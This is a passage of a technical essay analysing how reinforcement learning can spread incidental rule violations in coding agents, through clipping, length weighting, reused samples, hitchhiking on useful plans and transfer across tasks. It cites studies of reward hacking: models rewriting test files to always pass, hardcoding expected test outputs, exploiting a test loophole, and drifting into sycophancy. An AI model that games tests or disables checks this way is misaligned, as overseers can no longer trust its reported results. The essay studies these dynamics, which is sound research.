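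In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave two checkpoints of the same model identical rollouts with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the rollouts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both received the same number of wrong answers that were rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference. This suggests that some models may drift much further than others on an incidental violation under the same training, but not that the drift favours violating.

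### Dividing credit by length

The original GRPO objective, which Wu and colleagues also used, divides each rollout's total by its number of tokens. A token in a 10,000-token rollout therefore gets half the weight of a token in a 5,000-token rollout with the same advantage. If breaking a rule makes a rollout shorter, each of its tokens gets more weight.

Suppose the project's rules require the agent to run a code formatter before submitting, and the agent sometimes skips it. The hidden tests ignore formatting, so the success rate from this context is $m$ either way. Let the rollout have $L_1$ tokens if the agent skips the formatter and $L_0$ if it runs it, whether or not the repair succeeds. With baseline $b$, the average push towards skipping is

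$$p(1-p)\frac{m-b}{L_1} - (1-p)p\frac{m-b}{L_0} = p(1-p)(m-b)\left(\frac{1}{L_1}-\frac{1}{L_0}\right).$$

If the lengths are equal, the push is zero. If skipping makes the rollout shorter, the last factor is positive and the direction depends on $m-b$. GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which on average equals the success rate for the whole prompt. Training therefore reinforces the violation in contexts where the agent is more likely than usual to succeed, and discourages it in contexts where the agent is less likely than usual to succeed. (Neither the factor of $1-1/G$ nor division by the standard deviation changes the direction.)

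In the earlier example, the agent succeeds 70% of the time after reproducing the bug and 30% of the time otherwise, for an average of 50%. Suppose skipping the formatter shortens a rollout from 20,000 tokens to 18,000. If the agent has reproduced the bug, training pushes it towards skipping about as strongly as if skipping raised the success rate by 2.2 percentage points, and if it hasn't, training pushes it away from skipping equally strongly. At the first token of a rollout, the context is just the prompt, so $m$ equals the average and length doesn't have this effect.

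If one parameter controls skipping in both situations, these two pushes cancel only when the rollouts have the same lengths. Suppose the rollouts without a reproduced bug are twice as long because the agent spends more time searching. Saving 2,000 tokens out of 40,000 changes the weight by only about a quarter as much as saving 2,000 out of 20,000, so the net push favours skipping the formatter. It also favours skipping if the agent usually reaches the formatting step only when it has a promising repair.

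The debug-logging edit adds tokens, so the signs reverse. If it adds 50 tokens to a 20,000-token rollout, the effect after the agent has reproduced the bug is equivalent to lowering success by only 0.05 percentage points. In a 500-token rollout, the effect would be about 40 times as large.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that Dr. GRPO drops the length normalisation as well as the standard deviation. This avoids the problem. Dividing instead by the total number of tokens in the group would reduce the effect without removing it. In a group of 16 similar rollouts, each rollout's length would have about a sixteenth of the influence.

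### Learning from old samples

When several updates use the same batch, the rollouts gradually become out of date. Suppose the agent violated the rule with probability $p_{\text{old}}$ when it generated the batch and now does so with probability $p$. If the update ignores this difference and uses no importance ratio, the average push on an incidental violation is

$$p_{\text{old}}(1-p)(\mu-b) - (1-p_{\text{old}})p(\mu-b) = (p_{\text{old}}-p)(\mu-b),$$

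where $\mu$ is the success rate in that context.

With no baseline, training pushes the model towards the old rate, because the model in effect copies successful old rollouts. Suppose the agent edited the file in 10% of the old rollouts, now edits it in 20%, and succeeds 60% of the time either way. The average push is −0.06, the same as if the edit lowered success by 37.5 percentage points. This push can also restore a habit that other training has reduced.

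A baseline above the success rate has the opposite effect. In this example, a baseline of 0.9 gives a push of +0.03, so the edit moves further from its old rate. The push is zero when the baseline is 0.6, the true success rate.

The group mean produces this cancellation only in contexts where it matches the success rate. After the agent has reproduced the bug, its success rate is above the group mean, so old rollouts pull its habits towards their old rates. When it has not reproduced the bug, its success rate is below the group mean, and old rollouts push its habits away from those rates.

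The importance ratio solves this differently, by multiplying violating samples by $p/p_{\text{old}}$ and complying samples by $(1-p)/(1-p_{\text{old}})$. On average, this gives each option the weight it would have in samples from the current model. The average push on an incidental violation is then zero with any baseline, until clipping takes effect.

However, a ratio for a single token corrects only the choice of that token, and the tokens after it still come from the older model. If the older model could pass the tests only by turning off strict date checking, its rollouts will keep reinforcing that violation for a while after the newer model has learned to repair the parser without it.

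Making several passes over the same rollouts also multiplies the effect of chance imbalances in them. If a batch happens to contain more successful logging edits than expected, four passes with small steps move the logit about four times as far as one pass. Four fresh batches would typically move it only twice as far, because their imbalances partly cancel.

### Tracking a habit that the reward ignores

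The effects of length weighting and reused samples described above are derivations, but Shao and colleagues tested the effect of clipping almost directly, because under random rewards writing Python code had no effect on the reward. They compared ordinary GRPO with three versions in which clipping could not act. One removed clipping from the loss, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. Over 650 training steps, the share of answers with code rose in the run with clipping, and none of the other runs showed the same rise.

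This is evidence that clipping can strengthen a common habit, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The versions with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so the habit had less opportunity to change. Results without clipping in the loss also varied widely when the team repeated the training with different random seeds, and some of those runs reached high accuracy. The team tracked accuracy in the repeated runs but not the share of answers with code, so these runs do not show how consistently clipping affects the habit.

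When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers for using the word "python", more than 99% of answers contained code within 20 steps, whereas code use rose more gradually under random rewards. A habit that affects the reward can therefore spread much faster than one favoured only by clipping.

A more direct test would use coding agents that initially commit a harmless violation in 10%, 50% or 90% of rollouts. Researchers could train them on real test results, switch clipping, length weighting and importance correction on and off separately, and repeat each run with several seeds. With symmetric clipping, the violation rates of the 10% and 90% groups should move slightly apart. Length weighting should have its clearest effect when the violation saves many tokens. The violation should then become more common after a promising start and less common after a poor one. Training on old samples without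 a baseline or importance correction should keep the violation near its earlier rate.

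## Violations that accompany a useful choice

An incidental violation can spread simply because it is more common after some other choice that raises success, even when clipping, length weighting and old samples have no effect.

Suppose the date-parser agent starts with one of two plans. In plan A, it runs the parser on sample dates until one fails. In plan B, it reads the code and guesses where the fault is. Plan A succeeds 80% of the time and plan B 30%. The agent turns on debug logging in `settings.toml` in half of its plan A rollouts and in 5% of its plan B rollouts. Logging doesn't affect success under either plan.

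If the agent picks each plan half the time, 27.5% of rollouts contain the edit, and ten in eleven of those follow plan A. As a result, rollouts with the edit succeed 75.5% of the time and rollouts without it 47.2%, a gap of 28 percentage points, even though the edit has no effect on success.

Suppose separate parameters control the plan and the edit. The average push on the plan is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.125$ towards plan A. The average push on the edit is zero under both plans, because the plan is already part of the context when the agent decides about logging. Training therefore makes plan A more common without changing the logging rate within either plan.

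| Rollouts using plan A | Rollouts with the edit | Success with the edit | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 75.5% | 47.2% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 79.5% | 71.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

If training settles on plan A, the violation rate rises from 27.5% to 50%. With a step size of 0.01, the agent's use of plan A rises from 50% to 90% in about 2,700 rollouts, which adds 18 points to the violation rate. Over the same period, chance would typically move the logging rate within plan A by only about two points.

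A developer who plotted only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that training was rewarding the edit. The rate levels off at 50%, whereas the rate of a useful violation would keep rising. The gap in success between rollouts with and without the edit also disappears as plan B does. If the logging edit were instead more common under plan B, the same training would make it rarer.

A developer could find the cause immediately by dividing the log by plan, but would have to know which earlier choice to divide by. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, shows how much the choice of grouping can matter. Across tasks, failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, partly because hard tasks produce long runs whatever the outcome. But on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were 10% longer on average. This comparison still does not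 isolate the effect of length, because the agents that solved a task may have differed from the others in many ways.

### The covariance identity

The two-plan example is a case of a general rule. Let $V$ be 1 if a rollout contains the violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each rollout by a weight $w$, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The new violation rate is $\mathbb{E}[Vw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the old rollouts. Subtracting the old rate gives

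$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Vw]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The covariance is positive if rollouts with the violation tend to get larger weights. When training settles on plan A, $w$ is 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B. The covariance is then $0.25 - 0.275 \times 0.5 = 0.1125$. Dividing it by the average weight of 0.5 gives the 22.5-point increase.

The same formula applies when a developer keeps only the successful rollouts and trains the model to imitate them. The weight is then the reward, the covariance is 0.056, and the average weight is 0.55. If the model reproduces the successes exactly, one round of training raises the violation rate by 10.2 percentage points, to 37.7%.

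Evolutionary biologists know this identity from Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, who wrote the change in a gene's frequency as a covariance with reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. The fuller Price equation has a second term. With the weights scaled to average 1, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in an average trait as

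$$\Delta\bar v = \mathrm{Cov}(w,v) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta v].$$

$v$ can stand for the violation rate within a plan. The first term is then the change from using some plans more and others less, and the second is the change within the plans. If logging within plan A had also risen from 50% to 60%, the total increase would be 32.5 points, with 22.5 from the first term and 10 from the second. Frank treats natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods used to train neural networks, as cases of one scheme built on this equation. He also stresses that the equation only describes change, without any assumption about its causes.

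The covariance alone therefore can't distinguish a merely correlated violation from a useful one. Suppose there were only one plan, and an edit present in 27.5% of rollouts caused success to rise from 47.2% to 75.5%. It would have the same covariance with the reward as the useless logging edit, and one round of imitating successes would increase both by the same amount. Only the useful edit would keep spreading after plan B had disappeared.

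Philosophers of biology describe this difference as one between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait do better on average, and selection for it if having the trait causes them to do better. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, discusses a toy that he introduced in 1984 to illustrate the distinction. A child pours marbles through a filter with round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Only red marbles fall through, but they do so because they are round, so the toy selects for roundness. In the two-plan example, there is selection for plan A but only selection of debug logging.

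In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) describes the biological counterpart, genetic hitchhiking, in which a neutral or harmful gene spreads because it is close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. He also considers traits that always occur together, such as the heart pumping blood and making a thumping noise. Observation can't separate their effects, but an experimenter can muffle the noise and see whether the animal does worse. Similarly, if the agent switched on logging in every plan A rollout, training would never sample plan A without it, and the violation rate would rise to 100%. A developer could still block the logging edit and check whether the success rate fell.

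Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, observed the corresponding shift between plans in language models. They sorted solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems into reasoning patterns, and estimated each pattern's success rate by having models continue partial solutions that followed it. Training made the more successful patterns more common, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely changed. They did not track habits that had no effect on the answer, but any such habit more common in a favoured pattern would have spread with it, unless the habit became less common within that pattern.

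### A theorem about safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, apply the same identity to safety. They study training with an outcome reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each possible path $r$ through a response has a fixed probability of success, $g(r)$, and a fixed probability of being safe, $s(r)$. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, up to rescaling. The change in safety then satisfies

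$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s]\right| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average weight refer to the starting model. Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal.

If safety and success are statistically independent across paths, their covariance is zero and training leaves average safety unchanged, which Cho and colleagues call safety invariance. Safety and success are not independent in the two-plan example, because plan A has both the higher success rate and the higher violation rate. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy uses plan A 62% of the time and violates a rule in 33% of rollouts. With $\beta = 0.1$, it uses plan A 99% of the time and violates a rule in 49.7% of rollouts. Cho and colleagues trained with $\beta$ values of 0.0001 and 0.001, which are far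 too small for the penalty to keep much use of plan B at the optimum, although they stopped training early.

A second bound covers the case where independence fails. The change in safety is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the paths have moved. If the agent goes from an even split to plan A alone, this bound is 1, which allows the violation rate to change by up to 100 percentage points. The actual change is 22.5 points. The bound is even looser if the winning plan starts with a probability below 50%.

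Cho and colleagues compared six models trained on outcome rewards against their Qwen2.5 base models. Five had 7 billion parameters, of which four were trained on mathematics and one on coding. The sixth had 32 billion parameters and was trained on mathematics. The researchers trained three of these models themselves and took the others from public projects. They also tested two 32-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason by imitating written solutions.

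The safety tests used five sets of harmful requests, 1,418 in total, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other kinds of harm. One classifier scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, and another labelled it harmful or harmless. On average, outcome-rewarded training lowered the score by 0.019 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while imitation training raised them by 0.83 and about 25 percentage points.

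The average for outcome-rewarded training combines decreases in two models with increases in four. On BeaverTails, which has 1,000 requests and is the largest of the five sets, the share of harmful answers fell in both models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 62.6% to 52.6% in one and to 38.0% in the other. It rose by between 0.6 and 5.8 points in the other four models. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%. The share rose much more in the two imitation-trained models that started from the same model, to 27.5% and 50.3%. The evidence that outcome rewards do less damage than imitation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do no damage.

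These tests provide little evidence about violations inside agentic tasks. The harmful requests were not part of training, so no answer to them earned a reward. The theorem treats each prompt separately, and on a prompt without rewards every path has the same weight, so the covariance is zero whatever the model does. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so training on mathematics could still have changed how it responds to harmful requests, and the experiments measure this side effect. When an agent edits a forbidden file while repairing a parser, however, the same rollout breaks the rule and earns the reward. Violations and success would have to be independent within the task, and the two-plan example shows how easily this condition can fail.

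*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) shows how testing refusals alone can miss a change in a model's safety. The researchers trained models to answer ordinary questions by searching, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. On harmful requests, the trained Qwen model scored 92.5% for refusal, compared with 91.8% before training. But when a short prompt made the models search before they could refuse, the trained models' search queries were much less safe than those of the original models. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewarded queries that closely mirrored the question. That habit would be useful for ordinary questions, so this is not an incidental violation.

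### When violations accompany failure

The covariance can also be negative, in which case rewarding success reduces violations. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) tested tool-using agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker can plant instructions in the data an agent reads. A program checked every tool call against a written policy. Yu then trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful rollouts, whether or not they broke the policy. On new tasks, the share of rollouts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

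Most of the successful rollouts were already free of violations, probably because an agent that obeys a planted instruction often fails to do what the user asked. If so, these violations lower success directly, and no hitchhiking is involved. Removing the 71 successful rollouts that contained violations lowered the violation rate on new tasks only slightly further, to an average of 28.8% over three runs. In 26 of those 71, however, the forbidden call carried out something the user had requested. Such a violation could easily be useful, even though violations overall were associated with failure.

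The sign of the covariance between violations and reward depends on how common violations are in both failed and successful runs, so counting them only in successes is not enough to determine it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviewed 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full reward but a language-model judge reported a breach of procedure, and confirmed the breach in 30 of them. In some, the agent had offered compensation that the policy did not allow. Training on the reward would not be expected to change the overall rate of such breaches if they were equally common in failed runs, and would reduce it if they were more common there.

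### Habits that have stopped helping

A violation can also persist after it stops being useful. Suppose turning off strict date checking initially raises the agent's success rate from 40% to 70%, but the agent is also learning to repair the parser properly. Once the proper repair works just as well, $\Delta$ is zero, and on average training no longer changes how often the agent turns off the check.

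The longer the agent takes to learn the proper repair, the more common the leftover habit is. Suppose the violation rate starts at 10%, the step size is 0.01, and $\Delta$ shrinks steadily from 0.3 to zero. If the decline takes 5,000 rollouts in which the agent faces the choice, the violation rate ends at about 22%. If it takes 10,000, the rate ends at about 60%, and if it takes 20,000, at about 92%. Agents that are equally skilled at the end of training could therefore violate the rule at very different rates, even though the violation no longer helps any of them.

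*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post from April 2025, makes a similar argument about the reasoning that models write before they answer. It compares useless passages to vestigial organs, which remain after they have lost their function. A model might first learn to reach the right answer by writing out its reasoning, and later learn to find the answer without it. The reward then provides no incentive to stop writing the reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traces after-the-fact justifications to rewards that depend on whether the answer is accurate, not on whether the reasoning produced it.

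The post's main experiment uses a model from *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model followed this rule in about 99.5% of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. For the post, Arditi forced the trained model to answer without writing reasoning. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt, and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

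The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But guessing would be right about half the time, so removing the reasoning eliminated about a third to a half of the model's advantage over chance. An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues also suggests that the reasoning still affects the recommendation. They kept the model's reasoning, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the reasoning it had written, even when the changed prompt called for the opposite answer.

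The two tests are compatible if the model can often work out the answer from the nationality alone but relies on the written reasoning when it is available. The reasoning would then be partly redundant but still functional. Its persistence is also weak evidence about whether behaviors outlast their function, because a separate reward during training gave the model a reason to keep writing reasoning in the required format even if the text didn't help it answer.

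### Correlation over time and correlation in context

The post summarises its account in the heading "Reasoning is reinforced when it correlates with reward". This is compatible with the finding that, on average, training neither reinforces nor discourages an incidental choice in its own context, because the post's correlations are taken across many loan applications, with different applicants and different earlier sentences.

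The post's evidence is consistent with that finding. Arditi and colleagues trained models on several rules and found that a model tended to cite an attribute more often after training if citing it had originally gone with correct answers, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. One rule was to approve only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. Under this rule, a model that writes that a surplus is a good sign will probably approve the wrong people. Training can discourage that sentence because it causes errors, so the result can be explained without assuming that training also discourages useless text.

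A useless sentence can spread because it is more common after a successful opening, just as debug logging spreads with plan A. A sentence that caused success earlier in training can also persist after it stops helping. In both cases, the sentence would correlate with reward in a log of the whole run, but by the end it would have no effect.

### Would a length penalty remove the leftovers?

A commenter on the post objected that a pure outcome reward with a strong length penalty would remove most useless reasoning, if researchers tested the model on inputs like those in training. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but warned that it could encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The author added that a reward with a length penalty is no longer a pure outcome reward, because it depends on how the model reached the answer.

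A token penalty's effect on a rule violation depends on how many tokens the violation adds or saves. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. A leftover edit to `settings.toml` that adds 50 tokens would reduce the reward by 0.0005, equivalent to lowering the success rate by 0.05 percentage points. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and makes the edit in half of its rollouts, the penalty's effect would take about 2.6 million rollouts to exceed random drift. The same penalty would encourage violations that save tokens. Skipping the code formatter saves 2,000 tokens in the earlier example, so it would increase the reward by 0.02, as much as raising the success rate by two percentage points.

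## How a reinforced habit spreads to tasks where it does not help

In the two-plan example, each choice had its own parameters. A real agent uses the same parameters for every task, so an update from a task where a violation raises success can also make that violation more common on a task where it doesn't. Rollouts on the second task don't reverse this, because the outcome reward there doesn't, on average, make the violation more or less likely.

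### Two tasks that share part of a logit

Suppose the agent trains on two tasks from the same project. On the date parser, turning off strict checking in `settings.toml` raises its success rate by 30 percentage points. The other task is to speed up a report generator, and the tests for that give the same result whatever the settings file contains. The logits for making the forbidden edit are

$$\theta_1 = s + a, \qquad \theta_2 = s + b,$$

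where $s$ is a parameter that both tasks share, and $a$ and $b$ each belong to one task. A rollout on the date parser changes $s$ and $a$ by the same amount. This moves $\theta_1$ by twice that amount and $\theta_2$ by half as much as $\theta_1$. Rollouts on the report generator push $s$ and $b$ by $p_2(1-p_2)\Delta_2$ on average, which is zero.

If the agent starts by making the edit in 10% of rollouts on both tasks, the two rates rise together:

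| Edit rate on the date parser | Edit rate on the report generator |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 77% |

The result is very different if the edit does harm on the second task. With equal numbers of rollouts on both tasks, the average change in $\theta_2$ is proportional to

$$p_1(1-p_1)\Delta_1 + 2p_2(1-p_2)\Delta_2.$$

The first term is at most 0.075. If the edit lowers success on the report generator by 30 points, the second term outweighs the first once $p_2$ reaches about 15%, so the habit can't spread further. If the edit lowers success by only one point, the second term never falls below −0.005. The habit then spreads almost as it would without the second term, and undoing the spread takes more than ten times as many rollouts.

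Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the change in a model's output in one context as a sum over all the training samples, weighted by their rewards and by a measure of how similar the contexts are. Part of that measure compares feature vectors, the internal representations from which the last layer computes token probabilities. The average cosine similarity between samples' feature vectors (1 means the same direction) was 0.61 in one small open model and 0.66 in another. When the similarity is positive, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other, even in an unrelated context. The other part of the measure depends on how the features change, and it can distinguish contexts more finely. High feature similarity therefore makes some transfer likely but doesn't determine how far a particular habit will spread.

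### When other tasks push back

Sharing can also suppress a habit on the tasks where it helps. Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the scoring program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64.

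Let $V$ be the model's pass rate and $u$ the share of problems that accept a given wrong answer. That answer has an advantage of $1-V$ where the program accepts it and $-V$ where the program rejects it. If the model gives the answer equally often on every problem, and all the problems are equally coupled, the total push is proportional to

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

Sharing thus makes the wrong answer more common only if the fraction of problems that accept it exceeds the pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same answer can spread early and decline later. By contrast, tasks where an edit to a settings file is useless contribute zero to the sum, not $-V$, so even a few tasks where the edit helps can make it spread.

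Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem. When the same wrong answer earned a reward on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, but one extreme run accounted for much of that, and the median was 11%. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose in all ten runs where one wrong answer worked on every problem, by 60 percentage points on average, but still fell when each problem had its own. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems on which an answer earned a reward made almost no difference.

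In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a full-sized language model, GPT-OSS 20B, for complying with harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems and penalised it for complying with the same requests in plain form. In 60 training steps, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% for the mathematical phrasing and barely changed for plain requests. The penalty may not fully explain the result for plain requests, because the share also barely changed for requests phrased as a narrative scene, which training never penalised. It rose somewhat for requests phrased as code. The habit may have spread most to the phrasings that most resembled the rewarded one.

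### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread beyond the condition in which training rewarded it. Unlike an incidental rule violation, the habit was a harmless matter of style, and the reward favoured it directly.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality prompted to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

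To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher. Differences between tasks can't explain this, but an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Some of the extra reward could therefore have been for the creature words themselves, and the rest for the style that came with them.

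None of this explains why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without it. The two-task model produces this result if the tasks share almost the whole logit. For a rare habit, adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the probability by about the same factor whatever the starting rate. For example, an increase of 1 raises a rate of 1% to about 2.7% and a rate of 0.01% to about 0.027%. The habit can therefore spread fully and still appear far more often where it was already common.

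The words could also spread through fine-tuning data. OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics as well. A model that learns from such examples picks up the words even if it never receives the original reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it launched without Nerdy. OpenAI's figures do not separate the effect of shared parameters from the effect of training on reused outputs.

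Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the first route under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The trained model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and in 39% under other prompts. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour when there was no system prompt. With the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the training prompt but in only 4.5% under the others. The penalty had not covered most of those other prompts, so the effect of a penalty applied in one context can also spread to others.

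Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread further when the training prompt produced internal activations close to those produced by the default prompt. The distance between the two sets of activations correlated with how narrowly a habit stayed with its training prompt, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a Llama model. A habit learned in an ordinary working context may therefore spread further than one learned while playing an unusual character.

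Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on the LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. A model trained under a prompt that described it as a programmer hacked in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking. Training had never used the second prompt, so the model had never been rewarded for obeying it. With the penalty, hacking stayed at or below 0.2% under every prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty made the hack too rare for training to discover and reinforce. This fits the long wait that the growth formula predicts for rare violations.

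### From one trick to a general approach

A habit can change form when it spreads. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite a test file so that it always reported success. On a separate coding benchmark, the model instead wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into its programs. Among its solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model had evidently learned something broader than how to edit one file.

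Learning to hack rewards on one kind of task can also change a model's behaviour on quite different tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though sycophancy was not rewarded. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that open models that had learned to hack showed misaligned behaviour on some unrelated tests, though not consistently.

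The blog post *Physics of RL* examines when a general approach of this kind would beat skills specific to each task. Its example is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how the scoring works and acting on the conclusion. The post describes each training environment with a few quantities. Propensity is how often the model uses reward-seeking reasoning, and the skill gap, which plays the role of $\Delta$, is how much better it scores when it does. Learnability is how fast each approach improves with use. Transfer is how much of a gain in propensity or skill carries over to another environment.

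Under the model's assumptions, both approaches can eventually earn a perfect score, and each improves faster with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough lead and the direct approach improves slowly, or if it starts level but improves much faster. Otherwise the direct approach catches up in skill, and reward-seeking stops growing.

Adding environments can change whether reward-seeking or the direct skills win out. If all the environments are equally similar to one another, the equations are the same as for one environment, but with higher effective learnabilities. If reward-seeking starts with a lead and transfers at least as well as the direct skills, it takes over once there are enough environments. The rarer it is before training, the more environments this takes, and a plot of that threshold against its initial frequency is close to a straight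 line on logarithmic axes. Simulations gave the same pattern when some environments were more similar than others and similar ones transferred more to each other.

The growth formula for a single logit gives a comparable trade-off. Suppose several tasks share one logit for disabling an inconvenient check. The agent initially disables the check in 1% of rollouts, doing so raises its success rate by 30 percentage points, and the step size is 0.01. The agent needs 5,000 rollouts on each task to learn an honest solution that works just as well, and until then the violation keeps its full advantage. With one task, the violation rate has risen only to 1.2% by the time the honest solution makes the violation useless. With ten tasks, the shared logit is updated on 50,000 rollouts, and the rate reaches about 97%. Reaching 50% takes about seven tasks if the starting rate is 1%, and about 68 if it is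 0.1%.

These numbers depend on the assumption that honest solutions do not transfer at all, which favours the violation. If learning to repair one parser helped the agent repair the next, $\Delta$ would shrink sooner on every task. So the prediction that more diverse training favours general ways of gaming the score holds only if those ways transfer at least about as well as honest skill, and nobody has established that for language models.

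*Physics of RL* acknowledges that it simplifies by sorting each rollout into one of two types, treating reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adding up transfer from different environments linearly. It also assumes that getting better at the task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking approach, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Relaxing that assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A commenter suggested that it could instead be harder to reach, because if reward-seeking works only on top of the skills each task requires, training might just keep improving those skills. The post proposes fine-tuning models to have known skill gaps, training them on one environment at a time, and then checking whether the measured transfer predicts the results of training on several.

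### What selection does not settle

The post builds on the behavioral selection model, a more general account of how training shapes the motivations of AI systems. This account analyzes an AI system in terms of cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside the system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. To judge how strongly training favours a pattern, we can work out what the pattern would make the system do, then how those actions would affect the reward and the resulting training update.

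On this account, a useless edit to `settings.toml` does not contribute to its own reinforcement, because it does not raise the reward. But the edit may come from a broader pattern, such as a readiness to change any setting that might get in the way. If that pattern also leads the model to turn off strict checking on the date parser, and doing so raises the reward, training reinforces the whole pattern, including the useless edits on other tasks. Broad patterns also have an advantage on new tasks, because the model has no specialised habits for them yet.

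According to a later clarification of the model, patterns with different aims can produce identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. One agent might overwrite tests because it reasons about the scoring, and another because it has learned a separate trick for each kind of test. Both would have the same violation rate on the training tasks, but the first is more likely to find a new exploit on an unfamiliar task. The clarification also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motivations, which could matter more than selection.

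Starting tendencies matter too, especially when several patterns earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a single choice among three strategies, two that succeed equally often and one that does worse. The average update makes whichever good strategy started out more common increasingly dominant over the other. Suppose an agent repairs the parser and makes a useless edit in 10% of rollouts, repairs it without the edit in 20%, and fails in 70%. By the time it succeeds 95% of the time, it makes the edit in about 12% of rollouts and repairs the parser without it in 83%. If the agent instead starts by repairing the parser with the edit in 20% of rollouts and without it in 10%, it ends up making the edit in 83%.

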